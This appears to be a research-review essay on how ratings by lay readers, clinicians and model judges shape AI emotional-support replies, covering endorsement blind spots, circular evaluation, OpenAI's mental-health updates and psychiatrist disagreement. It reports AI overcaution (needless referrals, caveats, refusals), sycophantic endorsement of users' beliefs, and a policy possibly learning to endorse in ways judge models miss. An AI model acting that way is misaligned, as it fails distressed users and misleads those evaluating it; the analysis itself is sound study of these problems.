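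The 60% figure is 18 of 30 instances, with a confidence interval from 42% to 75%. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot, but the readers may simply have been more reluctant to say that a reply endorsed something. Lay majorities marked endorsement in 60% of the cases where both experts saw it and in 14% of the cases where neither did, a difference of 46 points. The difference was 45 points for Soothe and 47 for Reframe, so the readers told presence from absence about equally well for all three. A developer could partly correct for this reluctance by flagging a reply when any one of three raters marks endorsement, but this would produce more false alarms.

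The experts are a weak standard here too. There were only two, and their agreement of 0.40 on Endorse has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues did not test how many of the 30 instances a third expert would have caught, so it is hard to say how bad 60% is. However, the instances both experts marked were probably the clearest, and lay readers may miss more of the subtle ones.

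The readers rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat ratings less than half a point apart as equivalent, and the confidence interval for the difference (−0.08 to 0.27) fell well inside that margin.

A difference of less than half a point can still matter in training, though. Suppose the true difference is 0.27 points and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point (an invented figure). A reader would then prefer the friend's reply about 58% of the time. With β, the optimisation pressure, at 10, a policy that started out using both styles equally often would end up using the friend's style about 95% of the time. If the true difference is zero, readers' ratings would push the policy neither towards endorsement nor away from it.

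The helpfulness ratings also can't show whether readers like endorsement itself, because the prompts changed all three measures at once. Readers may have liked the friend's extra endorsement but wished for more of the therapist's reframing, or the reverse. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare each reply's helpfulness rating with the amount of endorsement in it.

Chi and colleagues studied only the first reply to each post, and they did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards. They accept that endorsement is sometimes right, for example when someone has been treated unfairly. The people who wrote the posts never rated the replies. They might have noticed less endorsement than the readers did because they already believed their own account, or they might have noticed more because they knew which parts were guesses.

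### Why readers find AI replies compassionate

Lay readers are poor at spotting endorsement, but across many studies they consistently rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 556 people compared replies by GPT-4 with replies by people. Some of the human replies came from laypeople whom the researchers had picked for their compassionate writing, and others came from crisis hotline volunteers. In the experiment that introduced the hotline volunteers, readers rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. Readers who did not know who had written the replies preferred GPT-4's 74% of the time, and those who did know preferred them 62% of the time.

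The comparison was a little unfair to the volunteers. Only five took part, and they had been trained for telephone calls, but here they each wrote a single message per situation. The researchers had also made up the situations, half of which were happy, so nobody was seeking support.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked readers to judge advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In their first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human-written advice for overall quality (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5), for recognising the friend's emotions and for seeming motivated to help. It had no clear advantage in seeming to share the friend's emotions. Labelling the advice as AI made no significant difference, so the readers' preference did not depend on thinking that a person had written it.

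Reviews that combine many studies find the same pattern. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite a review in which all 19 effects favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random AI reply would then beat a random human one about 65% of the time. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* puts the figure at 73% for ChatGPT against health professionals, across 13 studies. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* points out that those studies often relied on stand-ins for the patient and on unvalidated measures.

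Ovsyannikova and colleagues' last experiment gives some idea of what readers reward. GPT-4 beat the hotline volunteers by the most on caring (about 1 standard deviation), and by about half as much on understanding and validation. However, the validation score included "agreeing with the individual" as well as validating their feelings, so a developer who trained on it would be rewarding both.

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked at the text of the replies instead. They divided empathic writing into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating, advising and asking questions, and marked where each one appeared. Most AI replies followed the same template. They restated what the person said and validated their feelings, then gave advice or information, and often repeated these steps. The full template matched 83 to 90% of the AI replies in the first sample and 60 to 83% in a second sample from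 newer models. Replies by people were more varied.

The AI replies in the first sample again got higher empathy ratings than the human ones, and length does not seem to be the reason. The human replies averaged 234 words, while Llama 3.1's averaged 147 and still scored higher (4.14 against 3.71). The template is a plausible reason, but Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test it by varying only the template. Only about 1 to 11% of the AI replies contained a question, depending on the model, so Reply B, which ends with one, would be unusual.

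A template can also please readers more than users. A reader in these studies sees a few replies, each to a different person. Someone who talks to a chatbot about their problems every night would see the same structure repeatedly and may come to find it hollow.

Lay readers also tend to score supporters more generously than experts do. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts and a group of crowdworkers (ordinary people paid for small online tasks) scored 200 support conversations. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 measures. Their typical agreement with the experts was 0.33 (weighted kappa), compared with 0.58 between experts. In almost half of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the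 person's emotions or shown understanding.

Averaging several crowdworkers did not close the gap, and neither did an hour of training. This is consistent with much of the difference being bias that crowdworkers share rather than noise. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give credit for good intentions, while experts look at what the supporter wrote.

But the crowdworkers agreed with the people who had received the support more than the experts did. On six measures that the recipients also rated, typical agreement with them was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and recipients may agree only because both give high scores. Even so, a developer who wants to predict how supported someone will feel has little reason to prefer these experts. The experts seem more useful for catching dismissive replies that sound kind.

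### A policy trained on readers' choices

These studies measured what readers like, not what a policy learns from them. Better evidence on that comes from CARE, Huang and colleagues' method, whose scoring guides set the weight of understanding, comfort and encouragement to act at each turn. It works as follows:

1. People held emotional-support conversations with chatbots. The researchers stopped each conversation partway and had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write possible next replies.
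2. A separate group of annotators compared the replies in anonymous pairs. Three annotators judged each pair and the majority decided, which produced about 2,800 pairs with a preferred reply.
3. A guide-writing model read each conversation and wrote a guide for the next reply. Another model scored both replies against the guide. The guide-writer earned a reward if the annotators' preferred reply came out ahead.
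4. The researchers stopped training the guide-writer and used its guides to train the policy. The policy wrote six replies to each message, a model scored them against the guide, and training made the better ones more likely.

Huang and colleagues do not describe the annotators' training, so treating them as laypeople is an assumption. They were certainly third parties, because they chose between replies to someone else.

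The reward in step 3 shows how a preference among readers becomes a standard for good support. For each part of the guide, the researchers multiply its weight by tanh(d / 0.7), where d is the preferred reply's lead in points, and add up the results. The tanh function keeps each term between −1 and 1, so that one very large lead cannot dominate. In an invented example, the preferred reply scores 1 point higher on comfort, 1 point lower on understanding and the same on encouragement. A guide that gives comfort a weight of 0.5 and understanding 0.3 earns:

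0.5 × 0.89 − 0.3 × 0.89 = 0.18

A guide with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 earns 0.36. The guide-writer so learns to give comfort more weight in conversations like that one, whether the annotators chose the reply because it would help the user or because it read well.

The guides reproduced the annotators' choices only loosely. On 166 pairs that Huang and colleagues had kept out of training, the guides matched the annotators' choice 59% of the time and contradicted it 29% of the time, with ties in the rest. Before any training, the same model's guides had matched the annotators' choice 49% of the time and contradicted it 37%.

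Even so, learning from the preferences greatly improved the policy. It scored 91.4 on SentientBench with the full method, against 28.2 with a guide-writer that had not yet seen the preferences. A somewhat better match with the annotators seems too small a change to explain the whole gain. The rest may come from having fewer ties, since reinforcement learning needs rewards that differ between replies, and preference training halved the share of ties from 24% to 12%. This is a guess, and training an ordinary reward model on the same 2,800 pairs would help to test it.

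The gains were smaller in larger models. On EQ-Bench 3, CARE added 6.6 points to a model with 8 billion parameters, 5.1 points at 14 billion and 2.9 points at 32 billion.

Readers like validation and care, yet the policy CARE trained on their choices was, if anything, less warm than RLVER, the older method it built on. Three judge models all gave it lower warmth scores, although two of the three differences were small enough to be chance. It also paraphrased and advised less than RLVER and reframed more. This is mildly encouraging evidence that third-party preferences need not teach a policy to take the user's side. But Huang and colleagues did not measure endorsement, and a policy can reframe and endorse in the same reply.

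### When the same kind of rater trains and tests

The 15 annotators who preferred CARE to two earlier methods had backgrounds in psychology, so they differed from the training annotators. But Huang and colleagues drew the 50 test conversations from the same pool as the training pairs and set almost the same task, which was to read someone else's conversation and pick the better reply. The two earlier methods had not trained on choices of this kind. CARE's win is therefore good evidence that it learned what such readers prefer, but much weaker evidence that it supports people better.

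The problem is circularity, as in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update: a test by the same kind of rater that trained the policy counts their shared bias as improvement. In the earlier example about reliability, the true benefits of replies had a variance of 1, and the raters' shared but irrelevant liking had a variance of 4. With enough raters to remove the noise, the expected share of any rise in ratings that is real benefit is:

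1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Assuming that benefit and bias are independent and normally distributed, users gain 0.2 points of benefit when training raises the average rating by 1 point. A new panel with the same bias would also measure a 1-point gain, but a panel without that bias would measure a gain of only 0.2 points.

New raters guard against a different mistake, in which a policy learns the quirks of a few individuals, and new conversations guard against memorising the old ones. But neither removes a preference that nearly everyone in the rater pool holds.

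Model judges can create the same circularity. In *ESCRAG-R1*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of replies from the perspectives of a client, a counsellor and an outside judge. They trained a reward model on the 3,667 pairs with a clear winner. GPT-5-chat then scored the finished policy from the same three perspectives. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 8.63 out of 10, just ahead of the 8.59 for GPT-4o with access to the same kind of example replies. The three perspectives are not independent opinions, because they all come from one model.

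Huang and colleagues partly avoided this by using judges from three companies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had scored the replies during training, so a DeepSeek judge might favour the resulting model. On EMPA, CARE beat the best earlier method by 44 points with a DeepSeek judge, 55 with Gemini and 13 with GPT-5.5. The DeepSeek judge did not give CARE the largest gain, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the judge.

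A more convincing test would use raters whose errors are likely to differ from those of the training panel. If a policy trained on readers' choices also does better with the people who receive its replies, its improvement is less likely to be explained by the readers' tastes. Different groups can still share a bias, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers and recipients do. Clinicians also often disagree with one another.

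Developers could also check for particular behaviours, whether or not people like them, such as by counting how often a policy states guesses about other people's motives as fact before and after training on readers' choices. Chi and colleagues' two judge models agreed fairly well with the averaged expert scores for Endorse (0.63 and 0.65), so most of the counting could be automated. The count would stop being an independent check if the developer added it to the reward, because the policy could then learn to endorse in ways the judge models miss.

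## ChatGPT's responses to distress, reshaped with clinicians

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the work. Clinicians are an obvious choice for catching what lay readers miss, because they have seen how mania or suicidal thoughts can develop. They also bring professional habits that some users may not welcome.

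### What the clinicians did

The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists that OpenAI consults. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal replies to messages about mental health, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, and giving general advice.

OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what sensitive conversations look like and what the model should and should not do in them. It reviewed its definitions and policies with outside experts, then used the taxonomies to teach the model and track its performance.

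The clinicians' judgement could therefore shape the model in two ways. The model could learn directly from replies that clinicians had written or rated, or it could learn from the taxonomies, with another language model checking whether each reply complied. The second is much cheaper, but it means that OpenAI wrote the rules, experts commented on them, and a model applied them to each case. OpenAI does not say how much it relied on either method, or whether the clinicians' ratings ever served as a reward.

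The company also clarified in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that ChatGPT should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may stem from distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. Reply A, which tells the woman that cutting off her family is a healthy choice, would probably fall short of that standard. A grader would have to decide this without knowing whether her family had mistreated her for years.

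### Three measurements of the October update

OpenAI measured the update in three ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o. Language models graded replies to over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The company also estimated how often the model fell short in live traffic. These last two measurements compared the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5.

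| Area | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o | Automated tests: compliant replies, August to October | Live traffic: estimated fall in non-compliant replies since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% (677 replies) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 replies) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 97% | 80% |

The automated results look far better than the clinicians'. For psychosis and mania, a rise from 27% to 92% means that failures fell by 89%, while the clinicians saw a fall of 39%. The different baselines rule out a direct comparison. The conversations may also have differed, or the clinicians may have objected to faults that the taxonomies leave out.

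Another likely reason is how OpenAI chose the automated tests. OpenAI says it built them around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal replies, which lowers the old model's score. For example, two equally good models might each fail in 100 of 1,000 conversations, with only 50 failures in common. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 50%. This selection alone probably can't explain a rise to 92%, because the estimates from live traffic also improved a lot.

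The clinicians' percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A 39% fall could mean that undesired replies went from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. When they disagree, whoever writes the taxonomy has to choose between their judgments, and OpenAI does not explain how it chose.

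The automated and live figures both measure compliance with the taxonomies OpenAI used in training, so they are good evidence that the model learned the rules but poor evidence that the rules are right. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, although the raters came from the same network that advised on the update. OpenAI reported no outcomes for users, such as whether people in crisis contacted a helpline or felt safer the next day.

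### Risk that emerges over time

In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short, factual notes about signs of danger in a user's earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern, such as suicide or violence. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

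In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, related changes to training and policy increased safe replies by 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI again leaves out the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

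The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note might lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as a warning sign.

OpenAI has also made its tests longer. The older tests were typically long conversations seeded with bad replies from past models, and the new model wrote only the next reply (*GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, 2025). By March 2026 the company was also using simulated users, with graders checking every reply in the conversation. The table shows the share of replies that complied with policy, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released in August.

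| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The June update greatly improved ChatGPT's responses on self-harm, but GPT-5.6 Sol then lost about half of that gain, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released Sol anyway, noting that undesirable replies had not increased when it tried the model on real users. That is somewhat reassuring, but dangerous conversations are so rare that a live test can easily miss a change. OpenAI had warned of wide error bars when it reported such measurements for GPT-5.1.

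These percentages are per reply, so small differences add up over a conversation. If each reply independently had a 90.1% chance of complying, 35% of ten-reply conversations would be free of violations, compared with 71% at 96.7%. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures higher. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult.

Scores from different reports are not comparable either, because OpenAI revises its tests and sometimes the models. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on the simulated self-harm conversations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), 92.4% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and 81.6% in the August report.

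GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it handled conversations about self-harm and violence better than earlier models, even when no single message revealed the danger. OpenAI tested it both with and without safety information from earlier conversations.

An independent evaluation supports the claim of progress, at least for clear emergencies. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly to less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing or role play about suicide.

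### Who labelled an open counselling dataset

Outsiders can't inspect the data behind OpenAI's update, but they can inspect a smaller project that also drew on professional expertise. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, released PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 pairs of replies to people seeking counselling. They describe it as aligned with the preferences of professional psychotherapists. However, a language model chose the preferred reply in each pair:

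1. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good reply. Four cover empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three ask whether the reply encourages clients to explore their own thoughts, supports their control over decisions, and suits their readiness to change.
2. The researchers collected 26,483 messages from clients. For each one, they picked four language models at random from a pool of 20 and had them reply as therapists.
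3. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle, and the researchers averaged the seven scores.
4. The researchers kept pairs whose averages differed by at least 1 point and labelled the higher-scoring reply as preferred.

Two psychotherapists then checked 200 pairs, about half a percent of the dataset. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 of them and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. They agreed with each other on 174, or 87%, so GPT-4o matched the therapists about as well as they matched each other. This is a good result, but step 4 had already removed the close calls, where therapists would be most likely to disagree with GPT-4o.

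Like other weighted sums, an average of the scores for each principle can hide a serious fault. A reply that scores 1 for avoiding harm and 5 on everything else averages 4.4, while a dull but safe reply scores 3 on everything. The gap is large enough for the pair to enter the dataset, with the harmful reply marked as preferred.

The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the dataset matched GPT-4o's labels on about 98% of the test pairs. The therapists had matched the labels less often, though the test pairs were easier because they had wider gaps on average. Still, a reward model this accurate has probably also learned whatever the therapists would dispute in GPT-4o's scoring.

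The researchers then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote eight replies to every message, the reward model scored them, and the researchers used DPO to train the Llama model on the best and worst replies. Before training, GPT-4o rated the Llama model's replies above its own 29% of the time. After training, this rose to 87%, or 77% when the replies had to be similar in length.

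GPT-4o had also produced the training labels, so the more convincing evidence comes from the therapists. They compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them, and clearly preferred the trained model's. So training on a model's interpretation of professional principles can produce replies that professionals prefer, at least when they judge a single reply. The researchers did not test longer conversations or effects on clients, and they advise having a therapist review the replies before any client sees them.

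Having therapists label everything would be expensive but possible. Zhang and colleagues paid each therapist $1,500 for roughly 400 comparisons and some further scoring. At that rate, having one therapist judge each pair in PsyCoPref would cost up to about $140,000, which is a lot for a university but little for OpenAI. *CounselBench* uses professionals' own judgements, in the form of 2,000 evaluations from a project involving 100 mental health professionals, but its purpose is to test models.

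### Caution, referral and paternalism

Critics of clinician feedback worry that it makes models paternalistic. A clinician who misses a suicide risk may face an inquiry or a lawsuit, whereas hardly anyone investigates a needless referral. If clinicians bring that caution to their ratings, a model may learn to treat ordinary sadness as a symptom and send adults to a professional when they only wanted to talk, overriding their choice about what support to accept.

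But clinical expertise does not always lead to referrals. OpenAI's published reply to the user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts suggests contacting a mental health professional, a friend, a doctor and a crisis line. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, however, a client fears that relatives want to kill them and that strangers are poisoning their food. The trained model comforts the client, asks about other symptoms and offers to look for triggers together, but never suggests seeing a doctor. A referral would probably have been better.

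The difference may come from what each project asked of its experts. OpenAI had clinicians rate safety and aimed to guide people towards professional care. None of PsyCoPref's seven principles covers referral, and its models were playing therapists, who would have less reason to send the client elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that redirection can upset people. One *SENSE-7* participant felt that a chatbot had met a cry for help with a refusal, and OpenAI's head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* suggests this may be because many users are drawn to the human-like style that can be risky for people in crisis. But one participant's comment is only an anecdote, and the complaint about the safer model could have been about its tone rather than its referrals.

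In OpenAI's test of safety summaries, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. The test used everyday chats, where the summaries should rarely matter. The result suggests that the extra caution does not spoil ordinary conversations, but it does not show how people in distress feel about being redirected.

OpenAI seems to have thought its models were too cautious, and it designed GPT-5.3 Instant to produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. On a fixed set of tests, the model complied with the self-harm policy less often than GPT-5.2 Instant (89.5% against 92.3%). On a separate health benchmark, it became better at asking for missing information but about 10 points worse at handling emergency referrals. Cutting the caveats may have caused these declines, though OpenAI changed other things too. GPT-6 Astra later gave safer replies to risky requests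 while also making fewer needless refusals and judgemental caveats, so reducing caution does not have to make a model less safe.

Clinicians can answer that a good referral does not end the conversation. The reply about the aircraft also gently contradicts the delusion, offers exercises to calm the panic, promises to keep talking and asks what feels most frightening. OpenAI's sample reply to someone who prefers AI to people encourages them to connect with others, then asks what makes the chatbot easier to talk to. The *SENSE-7* participant got a refusal and a recommendation, which a clinician might have marked down too.

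The clinical case also rests on redirection helping someone at risk much more than it harms someone who is not. OpenAI estimates that about 15 in 10,000 weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a model redirected 90% of those 15 people and 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented), it would redirect about 14 people who are at risk and 100 who are not. Most redirections would be needless, which helps explain why users might find them patronising. Redirecting would still be worthwhile overall if the benefit to each person at risk were more than about seven times the harm of each needless redirection.

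That condition seems easy to meet when the danger is suicide, provided that redirection works. Unlike a chatbot, a person can visit, call an ambulance or remove a means of suicide. But OpenAI has not reported how many people act on ChatGPT's referrals. Someone who can't afford a therapist, or who has had a bad experience with a helpline, may get little from the referral and feel dismissed. They might then stop telling the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, which would make the next warning sign harder to spot.

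The argument from high stakes doesn't apply to everyday unhappiness. The woman whose sister left her out is hurt and angry, but nothing she has written suggests an emergency. Advising her to see a therapist would do little, and a clinician might well prefer reply B, which acknowledges her feelings and leaves the decision to her. A developer that collects clinician feedback only on emergencies has no evidence of what clinicians would want in her case, and the model may respond to her with the caution it learned for emergencies.

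OpenAI has since developed a set of tests with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company notes that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies. The new tests also include conversations about everyday stress and difficult relationships, which OpenAI says require, among other things, respect for people's agency.

Users can also decide some of this in advance. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need more support. A person who sets this up while well has agreed to the intervention, which removes much of the objection that it is paternalistic. The feature doesn't help people who never turn it on or who have nobody to name.

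## Three psychiatrists who rated the same 360 responses

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, which could mean moderate agreement or very little, depending on how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two clinicians sort replies into acceptable and unacceptable, and agree on 75% of them. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement if each approves half of the replies, and 68% if each approves 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

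kappa when each approves half = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

kappa when each approves 80% = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured agreement more carefully in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They had three psychiatrists rate the same 360 replies to people in distress, then interviewed them about their scores. The psychiatrists agreed poorly, partly because they wanted different things from a chatbot.

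### The ratings

The researchers wrote 90 messages covering ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. The messages varied in severity and directness. In one, a man says his "after-work routine" has become more elaborate, and in a more direct version he says he is drinking far more than he used to. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

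The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together. Each then independently scored every reply on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The table shows the reliability of a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
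| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor. An ICC can be low even when raters disagree only slightly, if the replies are much alike, and the harm scores cluster near the safe end of the scale. Across all factors, a psychiatrist's score was typically about half a point from the average of the three.

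The psychiatrists differed most over replies to people with hallucinations (an average distance of 0.60 points), suicidal thoughts (0.60), self-harm (0.57) and delusions (0.56). They differed least over ADHD (0.46). Jafari and colleagues suggest that clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is only 0.14 points, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26, and each category contains nine messages. Still, if psychiatrists agree least about the conversations where mistakes do the most harm, that is a bad sign for safety training.

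### One rater's row of twos

The boundaries factor covers whether a reply makes clear what a chatbot can't do and when to see a professional. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 replies that rater A scored 4.

Jafari and colleagues describe this as one rater scoring low when another scores high. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.20. But C also gave a 2 to 89% of the replies that A did not score 4. A constant gap between raters can make alpha negative, even if they never rank two replies in opposite orders.

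In the interview, Rater C said that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. C thought the reminder essential because a chatbot cannot know how isolated someone is or whom they can turn to. Rater A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The rubric may have caused part of the gap. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which leaves no obvious score for a reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. C seems to have given a 2 for a missing disclaimer alone. Separate yes-or-no questions about disclaimers and diagnosis would probably have brought the scores closer together. But A and C also disagree about whether a chatbot should remind a distressed person that it is a machine, and separate questions would not settle that.

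### Three ideas of a good reply

Rater A, a child and adolescent psychiatrist, asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Replies that avoided harm generally passed, even if they did little good.

Rater B, who treats adults, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B thinks a safe reply fails if it is "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat".

Rater C, who treats both children and adults, emphasised culture. A reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, and C marked down replies that ignored this. For the woman whose sister left her out, C might want to know what breaking with a family means in her community, but neither reply A nor reply B includes that question.

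The harm scores match these outlooks less closely. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most potential harm, but a 5 on their published rubric means no foreseeable harm. By that rubric, C's high scores would make C the least worried of the three, and B would be the most worried, ahead of the safety-minded A.

### What an average would teach

If one rater's ICC is r, the reliability of an average over n raters is:

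n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The single-rater ICC, pooled over all factors, was 0.269. Averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.52, and averaging nine gives 0.77, above the 0.75 that Jafari and colleagues count as excellent. For boundaries alone, it would take 32 raters to pass 0.75.

Even a reliable average may not match any psychiatrist's standard. When A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a slightly bossy reply with a partial disclaimer, which is not how either of them judged it.

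In this invented example, the psychiatrists score four replies to someone with suicidal thoughts, and each considers a 4 good enough.

| Reply | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line and firm instructions | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Warm conversation, little about emergency help | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| States that it is an AI, asks about family and community | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.7 |
| A little of everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

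Training on the average favours the last reply, which none of them finds good enough. But a single reply can give a crisis line, sound warm and ask about the person's family, and if all three psychiatrists gave it a 5, the average would favour it. Averaging does the most damage when their demands conflict. For example, C wants explicit reminders that the user is talking to an AI, which B might find cold.

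Averaging the scores can also remove most of a strict rater's influence. Only the differences between replies' scores matter in training, so C's twos would have almost no effect. C's view of boundaries would affect training mainly through the other 28 replies, which C scored about 3.6 on average. If the developer instead sent each reply to just one psychiatrist, the replies that went to C would look worse because C rated them.

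### Better agreement on narrower questions

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, and that pressing them to agree might make them conform instead of judging independently. They call the result an existence proof, meaning it shows that such disagreement can happen, and ask others to replicate it.

That caution is right because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so we cannot separate the outlook from that person's general strictness. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so we don't know how consistent each rater was. The interviews came after the ratings, and people asked to justify their scores may come up with a principle they hadn't applied consistently. The messages were also invented and the conversations ended after one reply, so the psychiatrists had to imagine who was writing.

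Other clinicians have agreed with each other much more. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked three mental health experts five yes-or-no questions about replies to people in crisis, such as whether the reply names the danger. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) re-analysed ratings made with the same five questions. Kappa ranged from 0.64 for naming the danger to 0.82 for giving a specific resource, such as a hotline number.

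*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed rubric on 90 simulated conversations. Six clinicians trained on a 30-item form, and three of them rated each conversation. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) scored simulated sessions on a standard scale of therapists' skills.

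| Study | Raters and task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists, eight 5-point scales | alpha −0.20 to 0.21 |
| Huang, Chbeir and colleagues | 2 CBT practitioners, eleven 7-point scales | alpha 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Shah and colleagues | 3 experts, five yes-or-no questions | kappa 0.78 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 30-item form | alpha 0.77 |

The conversations in Bentley and colleagues' study were about suicide risk, so agreement is possible even on that subject. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, which also employs the researchers, and may have shared its habits and policies. The replies also varied widely in quality, which makes agreement easier to detect. Even so, when two clinicians disagreed about the chatbot's behaviour, the most common split was between "best practice" and "potentially very harmful" (28% of 229 disagreements). A single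 item on the form could cause such a split.

Narrow questions improve agreement partly because whoever writes the rubric has already decided the disputed point. Under Bentley and colleagues' rubric, a chatbot loses points for not reminding users that it is an AI, which is C's position. Clinicians with A's outlook can apply that rule consistently without believing in it, so their agreement shows that the rule is clear without showing that it is good for users.

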